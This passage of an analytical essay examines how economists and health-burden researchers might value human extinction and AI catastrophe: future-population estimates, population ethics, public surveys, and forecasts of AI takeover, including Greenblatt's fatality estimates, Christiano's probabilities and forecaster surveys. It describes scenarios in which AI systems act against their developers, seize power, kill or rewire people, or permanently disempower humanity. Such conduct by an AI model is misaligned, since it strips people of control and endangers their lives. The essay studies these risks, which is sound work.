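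Economists often add up wellbeing instead of lost health. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the politician and economist Andrew Leigh sets out a standard formula that multiplies wellbeing at each future moment by a survival term, which equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. Extinction stops the total from growing, which counts as a loss when the total measures wellbeing but not when it measures illness. The size of the loss depends on the discount rate and on how many people would have lived.

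### How many people might live

About 100 billion people have lived so far. For the number still to come, Nick Bostrom offered what he considered a conservative estimate in a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He assumed that a billion people at a time could live on Earth for a billion years, with lives of 100 years each:

1 billion people × 1 billion years ÷ 100 years = 10¹⁶ lives

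This is ten million billion, or 1.25 million future people for everyone alive today. Other estimates rest on different assumptions about how long humanity lasts and whether it leaves the Earth. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) includes larger figures and a more cautious one, which assumes humanity lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. Leigh cites Toby Newberry's estimate of a billion billion future people for every person who has ever lived. Bostrom also gave separate figures for biological people and digital minds if humanity spreads through the reachable universe. The table converts these from years of life to lives, at 100 years per life.

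| Estimate | Future lives |
|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill, cautious figure | 10¹⁴ |
| Bostrom, Earth only | 10¹⁶ |
| Newberry | 10²⁹ |
| Bostrom, biological people in space | 10³² |
| Bostrom, digital minds in space | 10⁵² |

Bostrom's argument works with an estimate of only 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (one in 100 million) would then save 100 million lives in expectation. By this reasoning, a barely measurable reduction would do more good than almost anything a health ministry could achieve.

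The estimates describe how many people there could be if things went well for a very long time, not how many there will be. Huang and colleagues cite a 2020 projection in which the world's population peaks in 2064 and 183 countries have birth rates below replacement level by 2100. If every generation were three-quarters the size of the one before, all later generations together would be only three times as large as the present one. Birth rates will probably not stay that low for thousands of years, since groups that have more children become a larger share of the population. But nobody has much evidence about birth rates in the year 5000, let alone in a billion years.

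### Thorstad's criticism

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more damaging objection in *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022). People who worry about extinction usually think the risk is high. If it stays high, humanity will probably go extinct fairly soon even if it survives this century, and most of those 10¹⁶ people will never be born.

Suppose that there is a 20 percent risk of extinction in every century, and that a century adds a billion lives if humanity survives it. The expected length of the future is:

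0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4 centuries

That is 4 billion lives, half as many as there are people today. The chance of surviving even 100 centuries is about one in 5 billion. Now suppose that somebody removes this century's risk completely, but later centuries stay as dangerous as before:

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5 centuries

The gain is one century, or a billion lives. An analyst who multiplied the 20 percent risk by 10¹⁶ would get 2 million billion lives, which is 2 million times too high. The gain is one century at any constant level of risk. At 1 percent a century, humanity's expected future is much longer, but there is much less risk to remove now.

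A billion lives is more than any achievement in medicine has saved. But it is roughly comparable in size to the present population, so including future people no longer makes the number of people alive today negligible.

The usual reply is that the risk won't stay high. Carl Sagan and others have described the present as a time of perils, in which humanity has gained the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control that power. Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century and one in 10,000 in each century after that. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last about 10,000 more, so removing the 20 percent risk adds an expected 2,000 centuries, or 2 trillion lives.

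Thorstad answers that the risk would have to fall very far and quite soon, and he thinks the reasons to expect this are weak. Settling other planets, for example, would help against an asteroid but perhaps not against a hostile AI system that could follow people there. Many writers on AI expect a well-aligned superintelligence to guard against every other danger. That might work, but a system powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe for a million years looks a lot like the permanent regime that people who fear lock-in want to avoid.

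Defenders of the large estimates can also appeal to uncertainty. Someone who gives the time of perils only a 1 percent chance of being real still expects 20 billion lives from it, 20 times the gain under constant risk. This is a fair point, but it makes the answer depend on a small probability that nobody knows how to estimate. A better reply, I think, would be

 that some precautions last. If people learned how to build safe AI systems and kept that knowledge, later centuries would be safer too. Halving the risk permanently, from 20 to 10 percent a century, would lengthen the expected future from four centuries to nine, which gains five times as much as removing this century's risk alone.

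### Whether possible people count

These numbers matter only if it is a loss when possible people never live. On the total view it is, because an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, including the wellbeing of additional people. On this view, extinction prevents all the good lives that would have followed, and universal sterility is nearly as bad as killing everyone. Leigh finds it hard to believe that extra lives worth living have no moral value at all, and mentions parents who dream about their great-great-grandchildren. But the parents may want their descendants to be happy without thinking it would be better to have twice as many.

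The total view's main difficulty is what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. If 10 billion people have excellent lives, each worth 80 units of wellbeing, the total is 800 billion. If a trillion people have lives that are barely worth living, each worth 1 unit, the total is a trillion. On the total view, the second world is better, which seems wrong to most people who hear it. In 2021 a group of 29 philosophers and economists argued that a theory shouldn't be rejected merely because it has this implication. One reason is that every known alternative has some implication that seems about as bad.

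Jan Narveson argued in the 1960s and 1970s that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about creating happy people. This is a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. On this view, killing 8 billion people would be terrible because of the harm to them. Universal sterility would be bad for couples who wanted children, and for the last generation, who would grow old with no younger people to run the hospitals. It would not be bad for the children who were never born, because they would never exist. Someone who agrees with Narveson can accept that DALYs are right to leave out future people, at least where extinction is concerned.

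But the person-affecting view has trouble with ordinary decisions about the future. Suppose a government saves money by burying nuclear waste carelessly, and the waste poisons a town 300 years later. The cheap energy also changes where people live and whom they marry, so the town's inhabitants by then are different people from those who would otherwise have lived there. If their lives are still worth living, the policy hasn't made any of them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. A strict person-affecting view can't explain what the government did wrong. A looser version could compare the poisoned inhabitants with the healthy people who would have lived there instead, but it would then be counting people who never exist.

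Many people think that a couple who know their child would live briefly and in agony have a strong reason not to conceive it, but that a couple whose child would be happy have no duty to conceive. Philosophers call this the asymmetry. It has alarming implications when applied to the whole future, even though it sounds like common sense for a single family. If one in a million of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future people had a life that bad, there would be 10 billion such lives. The happy lives couldn't offset them, so a painless end to humanity would be an improvement. Some defenders reply that happy lives can offset miserable ones without giving anyone a reason to create more happy lives. They then need to explain why happiness can offset misery but can't add anything once the misery is gone.

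One can also value humanity's continuation without adding up lives. Johann Frick argued in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) that humanity is valuable in itself, as many people think a species or a language is. Edmund Burke described society in 1790 as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. Someone who agrees may feel that extinction would betray people who left their work for others to finish. These views explain why losing the last 80 million people might be far worse than losing any other 80 million, and they don't imply that a trillion dull lives are better than 10 billion excellent ones.

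These views give little help with comparisons. If humanity's survival has a value of its own, it is unclear whether a government should accept a thousand, a million or a billion extra deaths to lower the risk of extinction by 1 percent. It is also unclear what these views imply if everyone freely decides to have no children. Nobody would be wronged, and forcing people to have children to keep humanity going would be monstrous, but on these views something of great value would still be lost.

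### What the public thinks

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested Parfit's guess about what most people believe. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They used 80 percent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. People who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two. Choosing the last two meant that they found extinction uniquely bad.

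The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to one of five versions, then repeated the study with 855 Americans. In one version the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them, and in another it killed zebras. A third reminded participants to think about the long-term consequences. The last told them that, if humanity survived, it would live for a very long time in a future "better than today in every conceivable way".

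| Version | Britain: found extinction uniquely bad | United States: found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% |
| People die, with a wonderful future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% |

Parfit was right about how most people judge extinction. Schubert and colleagues think that participants focus on the victims, and that they pay more attention to the future when the immediate harm is smaller, as in the scenarios about sterility or zebras. The sterility result is the least certain, because among Americans the difference from the first version was not quite statistically significant. Even in Britain, slightly more than half of respondents saw a greater difference between no sterility and 80 percent sterility than between 80 percent and universal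 sterility.

The large effect of the wonderful future is harder to interpret. It shows that people care how good the future would be, but nobody can promise them a future without war, crime or sadness, so it is weak evidence of how they judge extinction in the real world. The percentages also exclude everyone who gave a different ranking at the start. In a separate test of Oxford students, a third of those who saw the basic version were excluded for this reason, and 37 percent of the rest found extinction uniquely bad.

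People who had made reducing existential risk their main cause answered very differently. In the basic version, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad. The sample is tiny, and the researchers recruited it partly through groups devoted to the subject, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. This difference may help explain why these people and public health officials so often misunderstand each other.

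Schubert and colleagues suggest that more careful thought might bring the public closer to Parfit's view. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But this is a correlation, and reflective people can also hold Narveson's view. In a separate American survey of 183 people, 78 percent called extinction bad. But when asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, they averaged 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to neutral.

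Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) later asked related questions in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, but did not repeat the comparison between 80 and 100 percent. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66 to 70 percent of participants thought extinction within the next century would be bad, 6 to 9 percent thought it would be good, and the rest thought it would be neither.

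How highly Americans prioritized preventing extinction depended heavily on the question. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction alone, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. Another American sample ranked it against seven other issues and placed it sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. A short course in multiplying probabilities by consequences, the method behind Bostrom's argument, didn't raise its priority.

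Burden researchers already use the public's judgments to decide how bad migraine is, so they can't dismiss its judgments about extinction without considering them, even though public opinion can't settle whether possible people count. Participants in the 2026 studies most strongly endorsed three reasons for thinking extinction bad: the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who would die. A DALY total could include only part of that pain, and neither of the other two.

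## How likely these outcomes are compared with mass death

Leaving disempowerment, lock-in and mass suffering out of a ranking by deaths and DALYs would matter little if they were far less likely than mass death. It is hard to tell whether they are. None of them has happened yet, so every probability below is somebody's judgment. Most published estimates also combine extinction with other permanent losses, and only a few people have tried to separate them.

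### How many people a takeover would kill

Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research in 2025, is the most detailed attempt to estimate how many people would die if AI systems acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions seized effectively all power. He guesses that such a takeover would kill about 50 percent of living people, on average across the ways it could go, and would have about a 25 percent chance of causing literal extinction. If everyone's death counts as 320 billion DALYs, the expected toll of a takeover is 160 billion, which includes nothing for the survivors' loss of control over their future.

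Greenblatt starts with industry. AI systems that cared nothing for people would probably kill everyone as a by-product of building, for example by boiling the oceans. But keeping people alive would be cheap. He thinks it would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and cost well under a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach, so even a very slight wish to spare people might be enough. He puts the chance of such a wish at 85 percent. The systems might care a little themselves, or expect a reward from someone who does, such as aliens they meet later. He also allows a 20 percent chance that a slight wish wouldn't suffice, perhaps because rival AI systems are racing each other and none can afford the delay:

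0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, or about 70 percent

After smaller adjustments, including one for a 30 percent chance that the systems care a good deal, he estimates a 15 percent chance that industrial expansion causes extinction, and an expected death toll from it of 30 percent of people.

The takeover could also kill people, because a pandemic or a war might make it easier. If industry doesn't kill everyone, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about 25 percent of people, with a 5 percent chance of extinction. He adds a 4 percent chance of extinction from AI systems that want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition. The three chances of extinction come to roughly 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die, which adds about 25 points and brings the expected share of people killed to about 50 percent.

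Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI system rewires their brains without their consent so that they adore it, or copies their minds into a computer against their will. He doesn't count people as dead if they agree to be copied. A DALY analyst would probably record the rewired people as healthy, and the volunteers as dead once their bodies were gone. The 50 percent figure therefore can't be used in a burden table without correction, though the correction for rewiring is probably small because he thinks rewiring is unlikely. He also excludes takeovers in which AI systems gain power by trading fairly with humans. That leaves out much of the slow loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and nobody has made a similar estimate of how many people would die in it.

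One reader replied to Greenblatt that the chance of AI systems caring about people even a little is no more than 10 to 15 percent. The reader argued that AI systems would care about humans in the right way only if alignment went very well, in which case there would be no takeover. A half-successful attempt would more likely produce a system that fills computers with crude simulated humans praising its work. Using 15 percent instead of 85 in the first step of Greenblatt's calculation gives people a 12 percent chance of surviving the industrial expansion, so nearly everyone would probably die.

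Another commenter expected either few deaths or extinction, with little in between. The commenter argued that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, so the AI systems would either lose early or have to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids would also keep deaths low until they failed, and then deaths would rise very quickly. The commenter compared this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. The commenter therefore estimated a 29 percent chance of extinction or a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8 percent chance that superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent.

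The commenter converts this into about 89 percent expected deaths given a takeover. That figure holds only if hardly any of the 63 percent are takeovers, so the calculation almost entirely excludes bloodless takeovers, the case a death count is worst at recording. The argument that people would fight is a good one if an AI system seizes power openly, but much weaker if people have already put it in charge of the army and the hospitals.

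Greenblatt thinks people should act much the same whether they expect an AI takeover to kill 25 or 90 percent of humanity, because humans would lose control and the future would probably be much worse either way. For an analyst who counts only deaths, moving from the lower estimate to the higher one raises the expected toll of a takeover from 80 billion to 288 billion DALYs.

### Christiano's figures from 2023

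Paul Christiano, who then led the Alignment Research Center, published a set of probabilities in 2023 because people kept confusing his estimate of extinction with his estimate of a bad future. He gave 22 percent to an AI takeover. He gave 20 percent to most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and 46 percent to humanity irreversibly damaging its future in the same ten years. His more detailed figures fit together like this:

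| | Most people die | Most people survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| No takeover | 9% | 15% | 24% |
| Total | 20% | 26% | 46% |

The 15 percent covers other ways of ruining the future, such as a permanent dystopia that humans create. Christiano therefore put more than half of his probability of irreversible damage on outcomes in which most people survive at least the first ten years. If he was roughly right, an analyst who counts only deaths misses most of the risk.

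He asked readers not to rely on the numbers. He said they had half a significant figure, and that he might answer 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after. Only one of the estimates, a 15 percent chance that AI systems built by humans would take over, had much to do with his own research.

The figures are also more than three years old, and Christiano has since become more worried about the near future. In September 2026 he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Loss of control is not extinction, but the article's headline mentions only extinction.

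Others that month talked about death alone. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports one such estimate. It covers the next ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. These estimates are easy to convert into DALYs, since 10 percent of 320 billion DALYs is 32 billion, but they can't be used to work out how much to add for futures in which people survive.

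### Twenty-two forecasters and a thousand years

Christiano and Greenblatt both work on preventing AI catastrophe, so sceptics' estimates are a useful comparison. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. After eight weeks of reading, arguing and revising their estimates, the median worried participant gave a 20 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the median sceptic gave 0.12 percent.

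"Existential catastrophe" had a narrower meaning here than in Ord's work. It covered extinction and a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either the population stayed below 1 million or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year. Billions of healthy people living under permanent AI rule would not count. One worried participant lowered their estimate from 65 to 55 percent after giving more weight to takeovers that don't promptly kill everyone, though they were no more hopeful that humans would stay in control.

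Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of severe outcomes. The set had exactly six members, and the median estimates for each by 2100 were:

| Outcome by 2100 | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| People deliberately use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction without anyone intending it | 3% | 0.01% |
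| Population falls below half its 2023 level, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Wellbeing falls below 4 out of 10, mainly because people use AI to do great harm | 2% | 4% |
| Wellbeing falls below 4 out of 10, mainly because of AI without human direction | 1% | 2.5% |

In the last two rows, the population stays above half its 2023 level. Wellbeing means the average rating, from 0 to 10, that people in the median country give their own lives. In 2020–2022 that country was Bolivia, at about 5.7.

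The worried group gave a 40 percent chance that at least one of the six outcomes would happen in the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30 percent. These estimates are much closer than their earlier ones of 20 percent and 0.12 percent, but this doesn't show that the groups had moved towards agreement, because the new question included more outcomes and covered 1,000 years instead of about 77.

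The medians for shorter periods help separate the effect of adding outcomes from the effect of lengthening the period. For the six outcomes before 2100, the worried group gave 35 percent and the sceptics 7.6 percent. Adding outcomes brings the groups much closer in relative terms, from a ratio of about 170 to less than 5, but widens the gap between them from 20 percentage points to 27. The gap shrinks to 10 points only when the period grows to 1,000 years, because the sceptics expected most of the risk to come after 2100. They gave 12 percent to the century after that and 20 percent to the following eight centuries, while the worried group gave 3 percent and 1 percent. (Medians for separate periods don't necessarily add up to the median for the whole.) The two groups broadly agreed that AI could eventually go badly wrong, but still disagreed about how likely this was within the lifetimes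 of people now alive.

The sceptics' medians for the two low-wellbeing outcomes by 2100 add up to 6.5 percent, about a hundred times their total for extinction. The worried group rated extinction about five times as likely as a miserable world without mass death. A count of deaths would therefore miss most of what the sceptics feared, but much less of what the worried group feared. Each group had 11 people, so these ratios are only a rough guide.

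Even the wider set would miss the healthy but powerless world, whose inhabitants might rate their lives at 9 out of 10. A separate question came closer, with participants naming the year by which AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over people as people have over other species. The worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The worried group therefore thought AI would more likely than not do so by 2045, yet gave only 35 percent to all six severe outcomes by 2100. Some of them must have expected humans to lose their dominant position without dying or becoming miserable. Some participants didn't regard that loss as bad.

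### Questions that join extinction to disempowerment

The largest surveys can't show how people divide their worry between death and loss of control, because they combine the two in one question. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to Kestin and Soares (2026) in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

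Suppose that two researchers both answer 5 percent but have different outcomes in mind. One puts the full 5 percent on extinction, which implies an expected loss of 16 billion DALYs. The other thinks AI systems will never kill everyone but might permanently rule over a healthy population, which implies no loss of DALYs and possibly a gain.

The word "similarly" also makes the answers hard to interpret, because respondents have to decide how bad a loss of control must be before it resembles extinction. A researcher who expects AI systems to rule, and approves of that, can honestly answer zero. The answer then combines a forecast with a moral judgment, and nobody can separate the two afterwards.

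Comparing answers to differently worded questions helps only a little. IFLScience reports that between 41 and 51 percent of the survey's respondents, depending on the version of the question they saw, gave at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or disempowerment, while 38 percent gave at least that chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction as the only example. Mentioning disempowerment may have raised the answers. But the question format could also explain the difference, because the 38 percent comes from a question that asked respondents to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

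Later writers often leave out the disempowerment part of the survey question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment, yet it gives the researchers' average as a 14.4 percent risk of extinction within 100 years. The survey's 100-year question also included disempowerment, so multiplying that figure by 8 billion people would count some survivors as dead.

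AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey against several other complaints. About 15 percent of the researchers contacted took part, the invitation didn't mention risk, and respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5 percent as everyone else. These are good reasons to doubt that a few alarmed respondents produced the result, but they don't show which half of the question respondents had in mind.

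AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had apparently not published the results by early December 2026. Its *FAQ* describes them as coming soon. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, said much the same in July 2025 in reply to AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. The latest published answers in the series are therefore still those from 2023, which predate most of the recent progress in AI.

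People who work on these risks full time also disagree about what a question combining extinction and disempowerment means. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25 percent, the mean was 34 percent, and the range was 5 to 95 percent.

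The respondents' comments show that they understood disempowerment differently, so an average of their estimates combines the probabilities of somewhat different outcomes. One respondent wouldn't call it disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if no humans like today's existed. Another put the chance of extinction below 10 percent and saw a significant chance of disempowerment, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. A third counted only futures that preserve few or none of our values, which excluded a deliberate handover to a successor species that shares many of them. A fourth wondered how much control most people have over their lives now.

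The sample is also unusual, since nearly everyone who attends such a meeting already thinks the risk is serious. Kestin and Soares found something similar at a Harvard talk in March 2026, where 89 attendees answered a version of the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 40 to 60 percent before the talk and 60 to 80 percent after it. Soares's talk was about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but the question also covered outcomes in which people live and lose power, so it isn't clear how many attendees came to expect death.

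### Asking researchers what worries them

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (2026) criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating AI researchers as if their expertise let them foresee such events. They also think asking for a probability hides how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are, and leaves no room to describe the danger in other terms. Their own survey, in June and July 2024, asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let respondents answer in their own words.

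They sorted 3,718 answers into categories by hand. Only about 3 percent named existential risk. Malicious use came first at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, gives the full list, which includes several concerns close to the subject here:

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
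| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

An open-ended question lets respondents separate worries that AI Impacts combines, and slightly more respondents mentioned control or concentrated power than existential risk. But the categories used to group the answers blur some of the same distinctions. Karanam's example of an answer about existential risk, "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction", names both outcomes. Concentration of power mostly means a few companies controlling computing power and data, which is far less extreme than a regime that lasts 1,000 years.

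The 3 percent is not an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. A researcher who gives extinction a 5 percent chance might still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening, so both surveys could be right about the same people. AI Impacts also points out that the London survey had a lower response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent, counting everyone who began the survey, but the 4,260 responses they analysed came from only about 4 percent of the people they invited.

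Opinion may have shifted since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. They might want this because they fear extinction, lost jobs or permanent dictatorship, so the result is stronger evidence that researchers are alarmed than of which outcomes alarm them.

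### Lock-in and mass suffering

Very few estimates exist for the remaining outcomes. The closest thing to a forecast of lock-in is the Forecasting Research Institute's question about people using AI to make life miserable, which gives a global surveillance state as its example. The median was 2 percent for the worried group and 4 percent for the sceptics. But the question doesn't require the state to last, so a dictatorship that fell after ten years could count. The question would also leave out a permanent regime whose citizens said they were content. Christiano's 15 percent includes permanent dystopias, but he didn't give a separate figure for them.

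In the February 2026 survey, 43 of the 59 leaders who responded favoured putting more resources into preventing people from using AI to take over, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on misaligned AI. This suggests that they think lock-in is neglected, but not necessarily that they think it is likely. One critic noted that widely read memos at the meeting had promoted preventing such takeovers as a priority, though the organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading them.

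Even fewer estimates exist for suffering on a very large scale. Greenblatt mentions that some survivors of a takeover could face conditions as bad as death or worse, but gives no probability. A reader asked Christiano how his non-fatal bad futures were distributed, noting the enormous difference between *1984* and maximally efficient torture. His published figures put both in the same total. The low-wellbeing outcomes in the 2023 study don't separate them either, since a world where people rate their lives at 3 out of 10 is unhappy but far from universal agony. Caviola and Saad's survey on digital minds is the nearest substitute, but they didn't ask respondents for the chance of suffering beyond anything in history.

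Better surveys would help, but their results would still be judgments rather than measurements. One sceptic in the 2023 study finished with an estimate a hundred times their first, and admitted that there was "frankly very little in the way of logic" behind the last revision. That estimate was for extinction, which is easy to define. A forecaster asked about lock-in would also have to decide how long it must last and who judges whether it is bad.

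## What happens when these outcomes are converted into deaths

An analyst who measures AI catastrophe in deaths has to decide how to count the futures in which people survive. Suppose AI has a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. In half of these cases everyone dies, and in the other half all 8 billion people stay healthy but permanently lose control of their future.

The simplest procedure is to count deaths as if every catastrophe kills everyone. With 8 billion people, a 10% chance of catastrophe then gives 800 million expected deaths. This is double the correct number because it counts healthy survivors as dead.

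Another procedure leaves out catastrophes that don't kill people. This gives the correct number of expected deaths, 400 million, but it counts the cases in which people lose control the same as cases in which AI goes well.

The analyst can also set a death-equivalent, the number of deaths judged to be as bad as some outcome other than death. Someone who thinks the loss of control is as bad as 2 billion deaths gets a result of 500 million. Someone who expects the new rulers to be cruel might set it at 12 billion, more than the number of people alive, and get a result of 1 billion.

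| Procedure | Expected deaths or death-equivalents | At 40 DALYs each |
|---|---|---|
| Treat every catastrophe as mass death | 800 million | 32 billion |
| Drop the part that doesn't kill | 400 million | 16 billion |
| Death-equivalent of 2 billion | 500 million | 20 billion |
| Death-equivalent of 12 billion | 1 billion | 40 billion |

Counting survivors as dead gives the same total as setting a death-equivalent of 8 billion, and leaving them out gives the same total as setting it at zero. All three procedures therefore involve a judgment about how bad it is to lose control, but only an analyst who sets a death-equivalent openly has to defend that judgment.

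Openly setting a rate for converting these outcomes into deaths has its own problems. The rate depends on whom the analyst asks, and a supporter of handing power to a good AI might choose zero or even a negative number. Burden researchers ask a similar question when they have people compare preventing illnesses with preventing deaths, but although those people have met someone who is ill, nobody has lived under permanent AI rule. The total is also easy to misread. A minister who hears "500 million deaths" may plan for that many bodies, even though a fifth of the figure represents people in good health.

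The choice of procedure also affects which policies look useful. Greenblatt thinks AI systems might spare people after a takeover if they had even a slight wish to do so. If engineers found a way to make AI systems spare people, counting every catastrophe as mass death would lead to the implausible conclusion that they had accomplished nothing, because a takeover would still be a catastrophe. Counting only deaths would imply, also implausibly, that making every takeover bloodless is as good as preventing all of them.

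### From Ord's 10 percent to a 1.03 percent risk of death

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make the most careful case for basing catastrophe policy on deaths. They argue that the United States should spend much more on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters even if future generations don't matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and estimate an American's risk of dying in one.

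They take their probabilities for the next 100 years from Toby Ord: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. (The 10 percent is a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2120 times a 20 percent chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives.) Assuming that the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

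If the risk is the same in every decade, that makes about 1.85 percent per decade. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, so a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion would kill at least five-ninths of them:

5/9 × 1.85% ≈ 1.03%

Shulman and Thornley estimate the risk at about 1 percent, after a small adjustment for Americans who will die of something else first. This is about ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident.

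Ord's 10 percent estimate for AI is the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes futures where people survive but have no control over what happens. Such a future meets the definition of a global catastrophe only if 5 billion people die as it comes about. By using the whole 10 percent, Shulman and Thornley treat every existential catastrophe from AI as if it involved mass death.

They do deal with the opposite mismatch. Ord gives nuclear war only a 0.1 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, because humanity would probably recover, so they use his 5 percent estimate for full-scale war instead. They assume in a footnote that such a war would kill at least 5 billion people. They also warn there that 3 percent is too low for pandemics, since one could kill 5 billion people without permanently ruining humanity's prospects. But they don't adjust for AI catastrophes that leave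 most people alive, either in the footnote or later in the chapter. The omission is surprising, because they also cite the survey of AI researchers that asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment, and they describe the question accurately.

If only half of Ord's 10 percent involves 5 billion deaths, the same steps give:

1 − (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 12.5% per century, or 1.32% per decade

5/9 × 1.32% ≈ 0.73%

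The figure of one half is an assumption, but it lowers an American's estimated risk of death by nearly 30 percent without any change in the estimated probability that AI goes wrong.

The true figure might be higher than 0.73 percent for two reasons. First, five-ninths is a minimum, and an AI catastrophe that kills 5 billion people might well kill everyone. If it always did, the risk would rise to about 0.96 percent, close to the original figure. Second, the pandemic estimate is too low, as stated in the footnote. But it would have to be about 8 percent instead of 3 to make up the whole difference, and the forecasters Shulman and Thornley cite put the chance of an engineered pathogen cutting the population by a tenth at only 7.6 percent.

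So 1.03 percent may be a reasonable estimate of the risk of dying, though partly by luck. The 0.73 percent figure is only a partial correction, because survivors are no longer counted as dead but are left out entirely, which removes half of Ord's AI risk from the analysis.

### Jones's model of AI risk as mortality risk

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Stanford economist Jones (2025) also bases his case on deaths. He notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in lost economic activity to limit Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. If AI is at least as likely to kill people over the next decade, he reasons, it might be worth spending a similar amount to prevent that.

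In his model, a typical person divides a yearly income between ordinary consumption and making AI safer. At the end of a period, usually ten years, AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The chance that it does is:

risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, x is what each of N people spends, and α sets how quickly spending reduces the risk. The first term is the risk that spending cannot remove, and the second shrinks as people spend more. The best amount to spend is the point where another dollar does as much good by raising the chance of survival as it would if the person spent it on their own consumption.

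| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction without spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money could remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Part of that share that one year's entire GDP would remove | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a person's remaining life, in years of average consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
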